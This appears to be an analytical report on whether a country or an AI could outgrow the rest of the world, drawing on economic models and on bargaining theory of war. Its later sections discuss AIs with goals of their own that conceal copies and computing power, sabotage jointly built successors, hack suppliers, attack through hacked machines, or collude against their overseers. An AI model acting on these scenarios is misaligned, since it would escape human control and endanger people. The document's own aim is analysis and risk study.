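| 2 | 3.3 | 1.25 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 10 | 1.7 | 6 |
| 4.5 | 20 | 1.8 | 11 |

In year 5 the leader's output becomes infinite under the equation. This is impossible, so the equation can only describe a period of acceleration that ends when the economy reaches some physical limit. The leader's dominance depends on how far ahead it is by then.

The follower is on the same path as the leader but with a fixed delay, here five years. In a more realistic example from Davidson, an economy that is 50% larger than another is about 14 years ahead at today's growth rate of 3%. If both accelerate until output doubles every two years, those 14 years amount to seven doublings, and the leader is 128 times as large.

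### Davidson's argument and the objections

Davidson expects growth to accelerate after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which in the essay means automating physical as well as cognitive work. Today an economy can't quickly turn extra output into extra workers. If machines did the work, it could, and those workers would produce still more output. Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth significantly. For one country to outgrow the others this way, growth would also have to accelerate until output doubled at least every couple of years. Davidson thinks it could eventually double in weeks. If countries neither traded nor learned from one another, the one that started largest would end up with more than 99% of world output.

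But countries do trade, and those that trade freely grow more like a single economy. Suppose the leader in the example faces three rival economies of size 1 instead of just one. If the three trade with one another but not with the leader, their combined output grows from 3 to 30 in three years, while the leader reaches 5. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the rest of the world could outgrow it in the same way. To be sure of winning, a country or bloc needs more than half of world output.

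A leader in AI might reach that share. Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during the industrial revolution. If American output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, its ratio to the rest of the world's output would rise from 1:3 to 8:3, giving the United States almost 73% of the total. The same growth would give China two thirds. One historical case is weak evidence for such a jump, but the United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

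No country is self-sufficient, however. Without ASML, the United States would have to rediscover how to make the machines that print advanced chips. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third. A leader with 60% of world output would keep that share, and if its output doubled every year it would recover in about 19 months. It could also separate gradually, or threaten to leave to get trade terms that preserved its lead. But the leader would keep its share after a sudden break only if both sides lost the same proportion of their output. If its output fell to a fifth and everyone else's to a third, its share would drop from 60% to 47%.

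Davidson finds diffusion the most convincing objection. A leader has to invent new technology, while followers can copy it, which is partly why Japan and later China grew much faster than the United States for decades. AI is also hard to keep secret. When OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, it published a graph showing how the model's performance rose with the computing power it used. Davidson believes the announcement alone made similar models much easier to build. Customers can also train their own models on the outputs of a model they rent, and engineers can take apart any robot they buy.

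A government that wanted to stop technology from diffusing abroad would have to block sales that its own companies want to make. When an American company sells technology to a German one, both gain, and other German companies learn something about how the technology works. This reduces America's share of future output, but Davidson points out that neither company has a reason to care. Banning the sale makes America poorer in the short run. By the test proposed earlier in this report, a ban whose only benefit is to keep others behind is economic conflict, while growing quickly is ordinary competition.

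Any one country also has only a minority of the world's factories and workers. Davidson expects American AIs to earn the most by telling German workers how to build robots in German factories. Those robots, and the robots they built, would then be in Germany.

Outgrowing the world could also set a dangerous precedent. Suppose 100 people have equal shares of the economy and 51 of them form a bloc and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresaw this might refuse to join the first bloc. Davidson replies that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together and that a national government could stop part of its economy from breaking away. Members might also use AI to make binding promises, or take the risk.

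Davidson concludes that a country or bloc could probably outgrow the rest of the world if it had more than half of world output, accepted some short-term losses and made a determined, well-coordinated effort to block diffusion. It is unclear whether anyone would make that effort. The most likely candidate is a US-led alliance that extends its existing chip controls to shut out authoritarian countries. Another is a small group that seizes power and uses obedient AIs to run the government and the economy.

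Even a huge lead might be temporary, because the leader would eventually reach the limits of technology and the others could catch up. Claims on space resources could make the lead permanent. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth, and if a country had 90% of world output when the rest of that energy became practical to use, it might claim 90% of the solar system and keep it. Davidson leaves open whether a country with 60% of world output could take nearly everything.

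### RAND's model of widening gaps

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) assigns a speed to diffusion and examines when other forces outweigh it. The model tracks the gaps between a leader and a follower in technology (how good their AI is), deployment (how much of it their economies use), hardware (how much they can run) and other capital. The gaps in technology, deployment and capital determine the gap in income. The model measures each gap as the logarithm of a ratio, so zero means parity and 0.69 means the leader has twice as much.

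The leader begins with a head start, which fades. After that, as long as hardware is plentiful, the gaps change each year as follows:

- technology gap: λₓ*x* + β*z*
- deployment gap: ρ*x* + λ_z*z*
- hardware gap: μ*y* + λₕ*h*

The letters *x*, *z*, *h* and *y* stand for the gaps in technology, deployment, hardware and income. Each λ is the rate at which a gap changes on its own. A negative λ means the gap fades, for instance because the follower copies the leader. If λₓ is −0.14, half the technology gap disappears in about five years. β measures how much an economy improves its AI by using it, ρ measures how much improvements in AI increase its use, and μ measures how much income goes into hardware.

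If λₓ is positive, the technology gap widens by itself, because better AI speeds up AI research. Sytsma calls this an intelligence explosion. But the lead can widen without one. If hardware is plentiful, this happens when

βρ > λₓλ_z.

Using AI widely helps the leader improve it, and better AI spreads more widely. The leader's technology and deployment gaps over its rival grow if this loop outpaces the forces that close them. Suppose the two gaps are equal and each loses 20% of its size a year. If each also adds 30% of its size to the other every year, both grow by 10% a year, because the product of the gains (0.3 × 0.3) is greater than the product of the losses (0.2 × 0.2). If each adds only 10%, both gaps shrink.

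When hardware is scarce, the leader can't use more AI until it has more machines to run it on. If investment adjusts quickly, the lead then widens when

βμ > λₓ(λₕ + μ).

In this loop, the leader spends its higher income on hardware, runs more AI, learns from running it and earns more again. If λₓ and λₕ are both −0.2 and μ is 0.1, the right-hand side is 0.02, so the lead widens whenever β is above 0.2. A shortage of hardware can therefore protect the leader instead of helping the follower.

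Since nobody knows most of these numbers, Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The head start lasted between 3 and 24 months, and capital adjusted either quickly or slowly. The table shows the outcomes after 20 years.

| Head start | Converge: fast capital | Converge: slow capital | Hundredfold income gap: fast capital | Hundredfold income gap: slow capital |
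|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20% | 24% | 46% | 39% |
| 6 months | 20% | 22% | 53% | 45% |
| 12 months | 21% | 20% | 57% | 46% |
| 24 months | 22% | 20% | 62% | 58% |

A longer head start barely affected whether the lead widened, but it made a hundredfold gap more likely. With a gap that large, a leader that spends 10% of its yearly income on hardware is spending ten times the follower's entire yearly output.

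About 28% of runs neither converged nor reached a hundredfold gap. Sytsma counts these as decisive economic advantages because the lead was still widening, but after 20 years the leader's income was on average only 1.3 times the follower's, so the follower was still a significant rival.

Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 (96%) included self-reinforcing AI progress. The hardware loop produced 80 of the others. The deployment loop produced only 2, because a shortage of hardware soon limits growth in the use of AI. The median time to a hundredfold gap was about 10 years with self-reinforcing progress and 14.5 years without it, according to Sytsma's summary of the results.

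### What the simulations can and cannot tell

These shares are not probabilities. Sytsma drew λₓ evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so AI progress reinforces the leader's advantage in over 60% of the draws. In the model, any positive λₓ eventually widens the lead, so much of the divergence results from the choice of range.

Readers with different beliefs can reweight the results. Roughly 2,500 runs should have had a positive λₓ, and 78% of those reached a hundredfold gap, compared with 5% to 6% of the other 1,500 or so. Someone who accepted the rest of the model but gave self-reinforcement only a 10% chance would put the chance of a hundredfold gap at about 13%, rather than the 51% found across all the runs.

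The upper limit of 0.50 is also a rough estimate. Sytsma started from an estimate that AI software doubles in efficiency every six months and assumed that automated research would quadruple that pace. The calculation also assumes that half of software progress matters for the technology gap and that a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader. If only a tenth stayed, the limit would be about 0.2.

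AI progress may not be self-reinforcing yet. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) calculate that it would sustain its own acceleration if each one-point gain on an index of AI capabilities made AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate the figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared, though it has been rising. Below the threshold, AI's percentage rate of improvement slows as it gets better, unless its developers add more chips or researchers. A follower with the same inputs would then narrow the gap even if it copied nothing.

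Cunningham and colleagues based the 9% on reports of how much AI helps engineers, and those reports vary widely. The AI Futures Project cites a study that found AI made coding 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast, and an internal Anthropic survey from April 2026 in which the average was four times.

Forecasts of full automation disagree too. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, simulate an economy that fully automates software research and 5% of research elsewhere, and find that growth becomes explosive within six years. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* points out that extra researchers help only if they can divide up the work and combine the results. A million copies of an AI might therefore add much less than a million times the progress of one.

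### Trying to stop a leader late

Sytsma also tested whether a follower could wait and still avoid a hundredfold gap. The test took the runs that had reached that gap and had the follower act when the leader's income was five times its own. "Full-stack denial" combined restrictions on advanced chips with other measures to slow the leader's research and expansion. "Ecosystem containment" kept the leader's AI out of other countries' markets.

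| Policy | Hundredfold gap avoided, with self-reinforcing AI progress | Hundredfold gap avoided, without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3% | 30% |
| Medium denial | 6% | 68% |
| Strong denial | 12% | 93% |
| Strong containment | 1% | 19% |

When strong denial failed to prevent the hundredfold gap, it delayed the gap by an average of 1.3 years if progress was self-reinforcing and 6.9 years if it was not. With self-reinforcing progress, acting earlier raised the success rate of strong denial to about a quarter. A follower that expects to be too late if it waits therefore has a reason to act early, perhaps by force.

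The contrast between the two columns depends partly on how Sytsma defined the policies. Strong denial lowers λₓ by 0.06, which turns a value of 0.05 negative but makes little difference to a value of 0.40. A government that could do more damage to the leader's research would have more success. The figures without self-reinforcing progress also come from only about 80 runs.

The model's diffusion rate is the same at every size of gap. Sytsma notes that if followers caught up faster when they were further behind, some leads that grow without limit in the model would settle at a large but finite size. The model also leaves out trade between the blocs.

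### How fast technology spreads

AI models currently spread quickly. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on an index from Epoch AI. A discussion of *How far behind are open models* matches DeepSeek's V4-Pro, an open-weight model from April 2026, with closed models released five to nine months earlier. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a very large lead in capability is unlikely because current security cannot prevent governments from stealing models. A government that stole a model would still need enough chips to run it and enough skill to improve it.

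A country can also have a good model without using it well. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) discusses Jeffrey Ding's argument that past technological revolutions favoured the countries that spread a new technology through their economies, not necessarily those that pioneered it. Sytsma similarly argues that although DeepSeek nearly matched American models in early 2025, the gaps in deployment and infrastructure remained.

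A lag of a few months could matter much more if progress sped up. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a follower that closes a fixed fraction of the capability gap each month, and distinguishes that gap from the calendar lag, which is the time since the leader was at the follower's current level. Suppose a follower does no research of its own but closes 10% of the gap each month by copying. If the leader gains 1 point a month, the gap settles at 10 points and the follower is ten months behind. If the leader gains 10 points a month, the follower is still ten months behind, but the gap settles at 100 points.

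Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project makes a similar point in the online discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*. Leaks, spying and reverse engineering happen at human speed. If Chinese technology advanced 100 times as fast as normal, American engineers would still take about as long to copy a new product, which would be obsolete by the time they finished. Davidson answered that AI would speed up copying too. In the example above, copying ten times as fast would return the gap to 10 points and cut the lag to one month.

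Kokotajlo assumed that only the leader had superhuman AI, while Davidson assumed that other countries had AI almost as good or could rent the leader's. Davidson accepted that a six-month lead might be too large to overcome during a very rapid burst of software progress, since it might be like having 1,000 times as many researchers, each thinking four times as fast. But when the burst ended, followers would get AI about as good as the leader's. If robots and factories then took many years to build up, the followers might still have time to catch up.

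### When the rivals are AIs

An AI that can copy itself gets a new worker whenever it gets enough computing power to run another copy. It still needs factories, mines and robots, which are harder to copy. The closest case in Davidson's essay is a single company with a temporary monopoly on the most advanced AI. The company would control almost all of the world's cognitive labour, but it would have to acquire more physical capital than everyone else combined before a competitor caught up.

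The rest of the world has about $400 trillion of physical capital, so the company couldn't simply buy enough. Davidson supposes it starts with $1 trillion and has nine months to expand. If its capital doubled every month, it would end up with $512 trillion. Davidson considers this unlikely because physical capital would probably take about a year to double just after AGI arrived. At that rate, $1 trillion would become only $1.7 trillion in nine months. Governments would also have strong national security reasons to step in.

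Davidson later decided that the nine months should start when the burst of software progress ended, since the company would have much better AI by then. This makes success more plausible, but Davidson would still bet against it. The version Davidson finds most plausible has a lead of about six months, $250 billion of capital and robots that double every month. At a constant rate, $250 billion would take almost eleven months to grow past $400 trillion, so the doubling would have to speed up.

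Coordination should be easier for a single AI than for a country. Copies with the same goals have no reason to undercut one another or sell secrets for private gain, so the AI doesn't need a government to ban such sales. They also have less reason to split into a winning half and a losing half. But if copies doing different jobs developed different goals, they would again have reason to split this way.

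An AI could also keep its technology more secret. Kokotajlo argues that once AIs do the research, no humans need to know the important secrets, and a human spy can't join a team of AIs in a data centre. But a stolen copy of an AI can do everything the original could when it was taken, whereas a human spy usually brings back only part of what an organisation knows. Theft would therefore happen less often, but a single theft could close much of the gap.

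Secrecy reduces revenue if it means turning away customers. Kokotajlo imagines a company that sells drugs, software and video games to pay for raw materials while keeping its best AI and robots for itself. But in Sytsma's model, wider use of AI improves it and brings in money for hardware. An AI that sold less would lose less to imitators, but it would also improve more slowly and earn less. It would do best if it could find very profitable products that revealed little about how it made them.

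The leader's suppliers could also demand a large share of the gains. Davidson's example is ASML, which could refuse a bad offer and wait six months for the second-best AI to make a better one. Kokotajlo thinks a superhuman AI could get around this by hacking ASML, buying it or luring away its suppliers. Davidson doubts hacking would work, because ASML keeps important information offline and in people's heads, and expects replacing the company to take many months. But if the leader could sabotage its competitors for years, ASML would have no better offer to wait for.

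Several weaker AIs could trade with one another and outgrow a leader that had less than half of total output, just as countries could. Their goals wouldn't have to match, but each would need to trust that the others wouldn't use the gains against it.

Sytsma assumes that AIs reliably do what their operators intend, so the model doesn't cover AIs that pursue goals of their own. Such an AI would also lack some of a state's protections. In the same online discussion, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace points out that the American economy is 1,000 times as large as North Korea's, yet the United States can't dominate North Korea because it could retaliate with nuclear weapons. An AI that served a nuclear power could rely on the same deterrent even after a rival outgrew it. An AI with no state behind it would probably need another way to deter an attack.

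## Why rivals might keep to economic means

Deterrence is one reason a contest between AIs might stay economic. Another is that fighting wastes things both sides want, so even bitter enemies should prefer a deal that reflects who would have won. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) uses a simple model to show how strong this argument is and where it fails.

### The bargaining range

Suppose A and B both want a prize worth 100. If they fight, A has a 60% chance of winning all of it, and whoever wins, A loses 10 and B loses 15 in the fighting. A therefore expects 60 − 10 = 50 from a fight, and B expects 40 − 15 = 25. Both would do better to split the prize so that A gets more than 50 and B gets more than 25, which means any split that gives A between 50 and 75.

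In general, if *p* is A's chance of winning and *c*_A and *c*_B are the two sides' costs of fighting as fractions of the prize, the bargaining range runs from *p* − *c*_A to *p* + *c*_B, so its width is their combined cost. Fearon wrote about states, but the model also fits AIs, whether they act for owners or for themselves. It assumes that there is a true probability that one side would win, that neither side likes gambling for its own sake, and that they can divide the prize.

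The same argument applies to economic attrition. The earlier war of attrition over a prize of 100 wasted the prize's whole value on average, while the fight in this example wastes 25. Any split would have been better for both sides. Since a price war can waste more value than a battle, it needs an explanation just as much.

Fearon's first explanation is private information. Suppose A thinks there is a 75% chance that B would lose 15 by fighting and a 25% chance that it would lose only 5. B would accept 25 in the first case but hold out for 35 in the second. If A offers 35, it keeps 65 for certain. If A offers 25, it has a 75% chance of keeping 75 and a 25% chance of a fight worth 50 to it, for an average of 68.75. A therefore makes the lower offer and accepts a 25% risk of war. B could say that it would lose only 5, but it would have reason to say so even if it would lose 15. Hidden reserves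 prolong price wars in the same way.

A deal can also fail because one side will later be able to break it and will want to. A seller that raises its prices under a truce has no guarantee that its rival will do the same, as the sham truces between vending machine operators showed. Human law makes this problem worse for AIs that act for firms. Courts won't enforce an agreement to divide a market, and regulators can block the purchase of a rival, which McGee considered cheaper than a price war.

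Finally, the rivals might want something they can't divide. For example, each AI might have a project that needs at least 90 units of the prize. Fearon finds this explanation less convincing, because rivals can usually pay each other, take turns or draw lots. Mafia families have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts. Powell (2006) also argues that a bargaining range exists even for an indivisible prize. A lottery that gives A a 60% chance of winning everything is worth 60 to A and 40 to B, so both do better than they would by fighting. But the loser must honour the result, so the problem becomes one of commitment.

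These explanations show why rivals might fail to agree, but not why they would then choose a price war over a bombing. In the example, A expects 50 from fighting and B expects 25, while neither expects to gain anything from an evenly matched war of attrition, so both should fight. They will keep to economic means only if violence would lose them more than the example assumes.

### What makes violence expensive

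The table adds three possible costs of violence to the example, one after another. The amounts are invented.

| Costs of fighting | A's expected gain from attacking | B's expected gain from attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 50 | 25 |
| Fighting also destroys 40% of the prize | 26 | 9 |
| It also ends trade worth 20 to each side | 6 | −11 |
| The attacker also has a 25% chance of suffering retaliation that costs 40 | −4 | −21 |

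With all three costs, each side would rather give up the prize than attack. The first two are enough to deter B, but it takes all three to deter A because A is stronger.

If rival AIs want chip factories, power stations and data centres, fighting over them destroys much of what the winner would gain. An AI that bombed TSMC's factories might win control of an industry that would take years to rebuild. But it would lose much less if it could take the machines intact, perhaps by hacking them or bribing their operators. An attacker also might not mind destroying chips that newer ones will soon outnumber. An AI with backups doesn't risk its life as a soldier does, and an AI that expects to lose everything has little reason to spare machines its rival would otherwise get.

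A system that depends on a rival's inputs has a reason to avoid war, because fighting would interrupt its supplies. If A gains 4 a year from trade with B and a war would stop that trade for five years, A would lose 20. This restraint weakens if A expects the trade to end anyway. If A expects B to cut it off next year, it would lose only 4 by going to war. Trade did not prevent war between Britain and Germany in 1914, although Britain had bought more German exports than any other country in 1913.

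Each AI also has a reason to depend less on its suppliers, since they can demand concessions, as China did with rare earths. An AI that learned to make its own chips would gain bargaining power and have one less reason to keep the peace. *AI Rights for Human Safety* proposes giving AIs property and contract rights so that they and humans both gain from trade. In an online discussion, one of its authors accepts that conditions could change so that no trade would benefit both sides. The same could happen between two AIs, especially if one outgrew the other.

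Retaliation deters an AI only if the victim survives and can work out who attacked. In the table, a 25% chance of losing 40 to retaliation lowers the attacker's expected gain by 10. If the attacker could cut that chance to 5% by acting through hacked machines, its expected gain would fall by only 2. Spreading copies around the world makes an AI harder to destroy, so its threat to retaliate is more believable, but it also makes the AI harder to punish if it attacks.

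Human law and owners also discourage attacks. Courts punish killing and sabotage more severely than unscrupulous business practices. An owner who caught an AI planning an attack would probably shut it down, but might be pleased if it drove a competitor out of business. This restraint works only while people can detect an attack and stop the AI responsible, and it does little if the owner is a government that wants the attack. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, sees little sign of an arms control agreement on AI between the United States and China, and considers their race limited only by financial and physical constraints.

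A side that expects to grow stronger has a reason to wait. If side A's chance of beating side B will rise from 60% to 80% in two years, a fight worth 50 to A today will be worth 70 then, and B may give in without a fight. But B can also foresee this, and may prefer to fight while its chances are better.

Waiting can also rule out a deal. *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* compares some of these deals to insurance, which nobody can buy for a house after lightning has struck it. Two AIs that don't know which will make the next breakthrough might agree to share the gains equally, but once one of them has a 95% chance of winning a fight, it will demand at least 85% of what is at stake.

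*What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* is more optimistic about restraint. It argues, partly from examples in nature, that powerful agents with conflicting goals overwhelmingly settle into mutual benefit, avoidance or indifference. But animals have had many generations to adapt to rivals whose strength changes slowly. An AI's rival could become twice as strong in a few months, leaving much less time to find a stable arrangement.

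### Deals that AIs could reach and humans could not

In their essay series *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) consider whether AIs could avoid the usual causes of war. Clifton suggests in one essay, *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, that AIs could reveal private information by letting copies of themselves inspect each other and report only what the two sides needed to reach a deal.

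Suppose B has a secret weapon that would be useless if A understood it. Human generals would struggle to prove that such a weapon worked without giving the secret away. A copy of A could instead study it on a sealed computer, report that A's chance of winning was 45% rather than 60%, and then be erased. A would then accept any share above 35 instead of 50. Clifton cites a proof that agents who can disclose information in return for a binding promise always have an efficient outcome available, though they may not choose it. B must also be sure that A's copy can't leak anything else.

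Reading a rival's code could also solve the commitment problem. Suppose two AIs each earn 2 from a truce and 0 if both break it. If only one breaks it, that AI earns 3 and the other loses 1. Each does better by breaking the truce, whatever the other does. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma, the standard example of a deal that both sides want but neither can trust the other to keep.

Each AI could instead hand its decision to a program that reads the other's program before acting. One such program, CliqueBot, cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. If both AIs choose CliqueBot, both earn 2, and neither can gain by switching because the other AI's CliqueBot would then cheat. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes Moshe Tennenholtz's more general theorem that programs that read each other can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each player more than its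 opponents could limit it to.

CliqueBot is fragile because even a trivial difference between two versions makes them defect against each other. DupocBot avoids this by cooperating with any program that it can prove will cooperate with it. Two copies of DupocBot cooperate if their search allows long enough proofs, even though each seems to need a proof about the other before it can act.

Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, tested how much information such programs need about each other to cooperate. They gave each of eight programs only partial evidence about which opponent it faced. When the programs required 80% confidence before cooperating, full cooperation became possible once the evidence removed 48% of their uncertainty. At 47%, they always ended up cheating each other. Programs that required only 50%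 confidence needed evidence that removed 14% of their uncertainty, and programs that required certainty needed full transparency.

This suggests that AIs could reach deals without perfect inspection, although a small loss of transparency could suddenly end cooperation. The exact thresholds come from a toy game and probably wouldn't apply to real AIs. Duclaux and colleagues worry about such cooperation because AIs that can trust each other could also collude against the people overseeing them.

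Language models can already read simple strategies fairly well. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models 239 programs that play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked them to predict whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model was right 88% of the time when the researchers hid the strategies' names, and 84% when they also scrambled nearly every other name in the code. In a separate experiment, agents wrote programs that their opponents could read and respond to in the next round. Agents told to use deception did little better than their opponents. But these programs were short pieces of Python, while a large AI consists mostly of billions of numbers that nobody can read in the same way.

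### Joint successors and merged goals

Two AIs could also build a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty. Clifton calls this a "value handshake". An online essay, *Freeing Thucydides*, proposes giving such an AI control of weapons so that it can punish anyone who breaks the treaty, and the AI Futures Project's scenario includes such an enforcer. The American states did something similar when they gave a federal government power over them. Rival AIs could train the enforcer together, inspect its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and hold them jointly.

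However, one side might secretly sabotage the successor, and any tool for detecting sabotage would itself need checking. *Freeing Thucydides* argues that the check doesn't have to be perfect. In the original example, a deal in the middle of the bargaining range gives A 62.5. If A would get nothing from a sabotaged successor, it should still accept the deal as long as the chance of sabotage is below 20%, because 80% of 62.5 is 50, which is what A expects from fighting. If fighting would also destroy 40% of the prize, A could accept a chance of up to 56%. A reader objects that rising stakes might make the remaining uncertainty intolerable and lead to war. On these numbers, that depends on whether the cost of war rises along with the value of winning.

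The successor also needs a goal. Adding the two AIs' goals together, weighted by strength, could leave the weaker AI with nothing. If each AI values every unit of resources equally, a successor that weights A's goal at 0.6 and B's at 0.4 will give A everything, because each unit adds more to the weighted total when it goes to A. B would then do better to fight. The AIs could avoid this by fixing their shares in advance or by using a lottery to choose whose goal the successor will pursue.

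Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, found a different problem with fixed weights. They imagine a robot that divides a cake between Alice and Bob, who each value half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30. Alice is 90% sure the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. If the robot splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when the cake is red and to Bob when the cake is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. No robot with fixed weights can give both of them 27.

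The robot must instead give more weight to whoever made the better predictions. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red, their new weights are 0.9 and 0.1, so Alice gets the cake. Two AIs that disagreed about the future could both find a successor like this attractive, but one of them would end up with much less than it expected and might try to back out. Critch and Russell also assume that the two sides know each other's beliefs and still disagree. Fearon argues that fully rational agents with the same information would not disagree.

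### Whether more capable agents fight less

Greater ability should reduce conflict between AIs if they can inspect each other and build systems to enforce their agreements. But they would still have to agree on how to divide resources, and ability alone doesn't determine which division they should choose. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* argues that even a superintelligent Kennedy and Khrushchev might have failed to resolve the Cuban missile crisis, because there can be many good settlements and each side prefers different ones.

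Better commitments can make this problem worse. In a research agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of two AIs that each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource. If each can see what the other has done only after a delay, both may be committed before they discover that their demands add up to 120%.

The agenda's suggested remedies include simulated war. The AIs bargain as usual, but if they fail to agree, they accept the result of a simulation instead of fighting. In the original example, the simulated outcome would be worth 60 to A and 40 to B, compared with 50 and 25 for a real war. However, the AIs would have less to fear from a breakdown in bargaining, so they might make bigger demands. Each would therefore want proof that the simulation had not led the other to demand more.

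Another remedy is a surrogate goal. An AI could build its successor to care slightly more about something harmless, such as preventing simulations of clouds, than about its original goal. A rival would then threaten to simulate clouds, and carrying out the threat would do little damage.

DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* examines AIs that make commitments at different times and don't necessarily reach an equilibrium. An AI might stop listening to its rival so that the rival can't gain by committing first. If both do this, they can again commit to incompatible demands.

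Clifton also expects that, in some cases, AIs will gain dangerous abilities before useful ones. Early AIs might be able to start a destructive conflict before they can inspect each other or design a reliable successor. An AI in a close race might not spend time making itself transparent if this would let its rival get ahead. Even modest improvements in AIs' ability to make commitments could do harm by making them more willing to issue threats.

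Greater ability doesn't remove hostility either. Suppose each AI in the original example counts every unit its rival gets as a loss of half a unit. The bargaining range shrinks from 50–75 to about 58–67. If each counts it as a loss of a full unit, only a split of 62.5 is as good as fighting for both, and no deal makes both better off. Clifton thinks such extreme spite is unlikely, but notes that training could encourage a milder form by rewarding agents for beating their opponents rather than for doing well.

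Verification is harder if an AI can hide copies or computing power. An AI can check that its rival's program will honour a treaty, and perhaps that the rival is running that program. Neither check proves that the rival has no other copy, with different instructions, on a rented machine. An AI can win a war of attrition just by showing that it has large reserves, but to make a disarmament deal it has to prove that it has no hidden ones.

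Suppose A and B agree on the middle of the range, which leaves B with 37.5, but B has secretly kept enough chips to raise its chance of winning a fight from 40% to 60%. Fighting is now worth 60 − 15 = 45 to B, so B gains by breaking the deal. If A suspects this beforehand, it may refuse to sign even when B is honest.

*Freeing Thucydides* points out that large operations are hard to conceal. A big data centre needs a lot of power and cooling, while a copy of a model can be stored on a few hard drives. AIs might therefore find it easier to limit the chips that copies run on than to count the copies. Inspectors could visit the data centres of AIs that serve governments, but would struggle to find all the machines available to an AI that rents or steals them.

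## How an economic contest turns violent

An AI that is losing an economic contest can give up, keep spending resources, or attack if it has the means. The best time to attack may be before its rival gets too far ahead. Fearon treats this as a commitment problem, because a side that is about to become stronger can't commit itself to being generous later.

### When attacking now beats waiting

Suppose A and B share a prize that yields 1 unit a year. Each values a unit received next year at 0.9 units today, so the whole stream is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 units. A war would permanently decide who gets the stream, and each side would lose 2 units by fighting. B has a 50% chance of winning a war today, but A is growing faster, and from next year B's chance will be only 20%.

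If B attacks now, it can expect 0.5 × 10 − 2 = 3. If it waits a year, war will be worth 0.2 × 10 − 2 = 0, and A will no longer have to offer B anything to keep the peace. Today, A can offer at most the whole of this year's unit. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1 to B, which is less than 3, so B attacks.

Both sides could have done better than war. A also expects 3 from the war, so together they expect 6 out of a possible 10. If A gave B 0.4 units every year, B would get 4 and A would get 6. But B knows that A would have no reason to keep giving B units after the first year.

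B would hold off if it expected a smaller decline. If its chance next year were 45%, a war then would be worth 2.5, and peace could be worth up to 1 + 0.9 × 2.5 = 3.25 today. The break-even point is about 42%. In general, B attacks when

*pV* − *c* > 1 + δ(*qV* − *c*)

Here *p* is B's chance of winning now, *q* is its chance next year, *V* is the value of the whole stream, *c* is the cost of war and δ is the discount factor. If *qV* − *c* is negative, B would rather give in than fight next year, so the bracket counts as zero.

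The speed of the decline matters as well as its size. Suppose B's chance falls from 50% to 20% over six years, by 5 points a year. A can then keep the peace by giving B 0.75 units in the first year and less each year after that. B ends up just as weak as before, but it would never gain by attacking. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* cites later work by Fearon with a similar result: rational rivals may be able to bargain their way through a gradual shift in power, while sudden shifts are among the most dangerous. An AI that outgrew its rival along the accelerating path described earlier might shift the balance slowly at first and then very fast.

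Growing quickly is ordinary competition, but it can provoke a war if it succeeds. The danger is greatest early, because once B's chance of winning falls below 20%, B expects to lose more than it gains by attacking. This is consistent with RAND's finding that late intervention is less effective.

Many declining powers have considered a preventive attack and held back. *Superintelligence Strategy* notes that Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack happened, but Israel did bomb an Iraqi reactor in 1981. The expected damage from war is one likely reason for the difference. In the example, B would rather be outgrown than fight if the damage it suffered from war exceeded 4.

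### Cutting off a vital input

An AI can weaken a rival as quickly by denying it something it needs as by outgrowing it. In a war of attrition, an AI that is running out of reserves can only quit or keep spending them. If it can also attack, it has a reason to do so before its reserves run out.

Japan faced such a deadline in 1941. After Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina in July, the United States froze Japan's assets, and within weeks the freeze had in effect stopped American oil exports to Japan. Japan had been buying about four fifths of its oil from the United States. Britain and the Dutch East Indies also cut off trade. Japan had enough oil in stock for perhaps two years, and its naval leaders argued that if war was coming, it should come before the oil ran down. In December Japan attacked Pearl Harbor and began invading South-East Asia, where it hoped to seize the Dutch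 oilfields.

Historians disagree about the embargo's part in this. Jonathan Utley argued that Roosevelt meant to let some oil through and that officials applied the freeze more strictly than he intended. Waldo Heinrichs argued that Roosevelt wanted a hard line, partly to keep Japan from attacking the Soviet Union. Others point to Japan's earlier war in China, which Washington wanted Japan to abandon and the Japanese army refused to give up. They argue that the two countries were already heading for a clash and that the embargo mostly affected its timing.

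Under the embargo, Japan could get its oil back only by giving up conquests that its leaders thought essential. China's cut-off of magnets in 2025, by contrast, hurt American factories but didn't threaten to decide a war, and both governments had restrictions they could lift in exchange. An AI that cuts off a rival's chips is less likely to provoke an attack if it makes a demand the rival can meet and survive.

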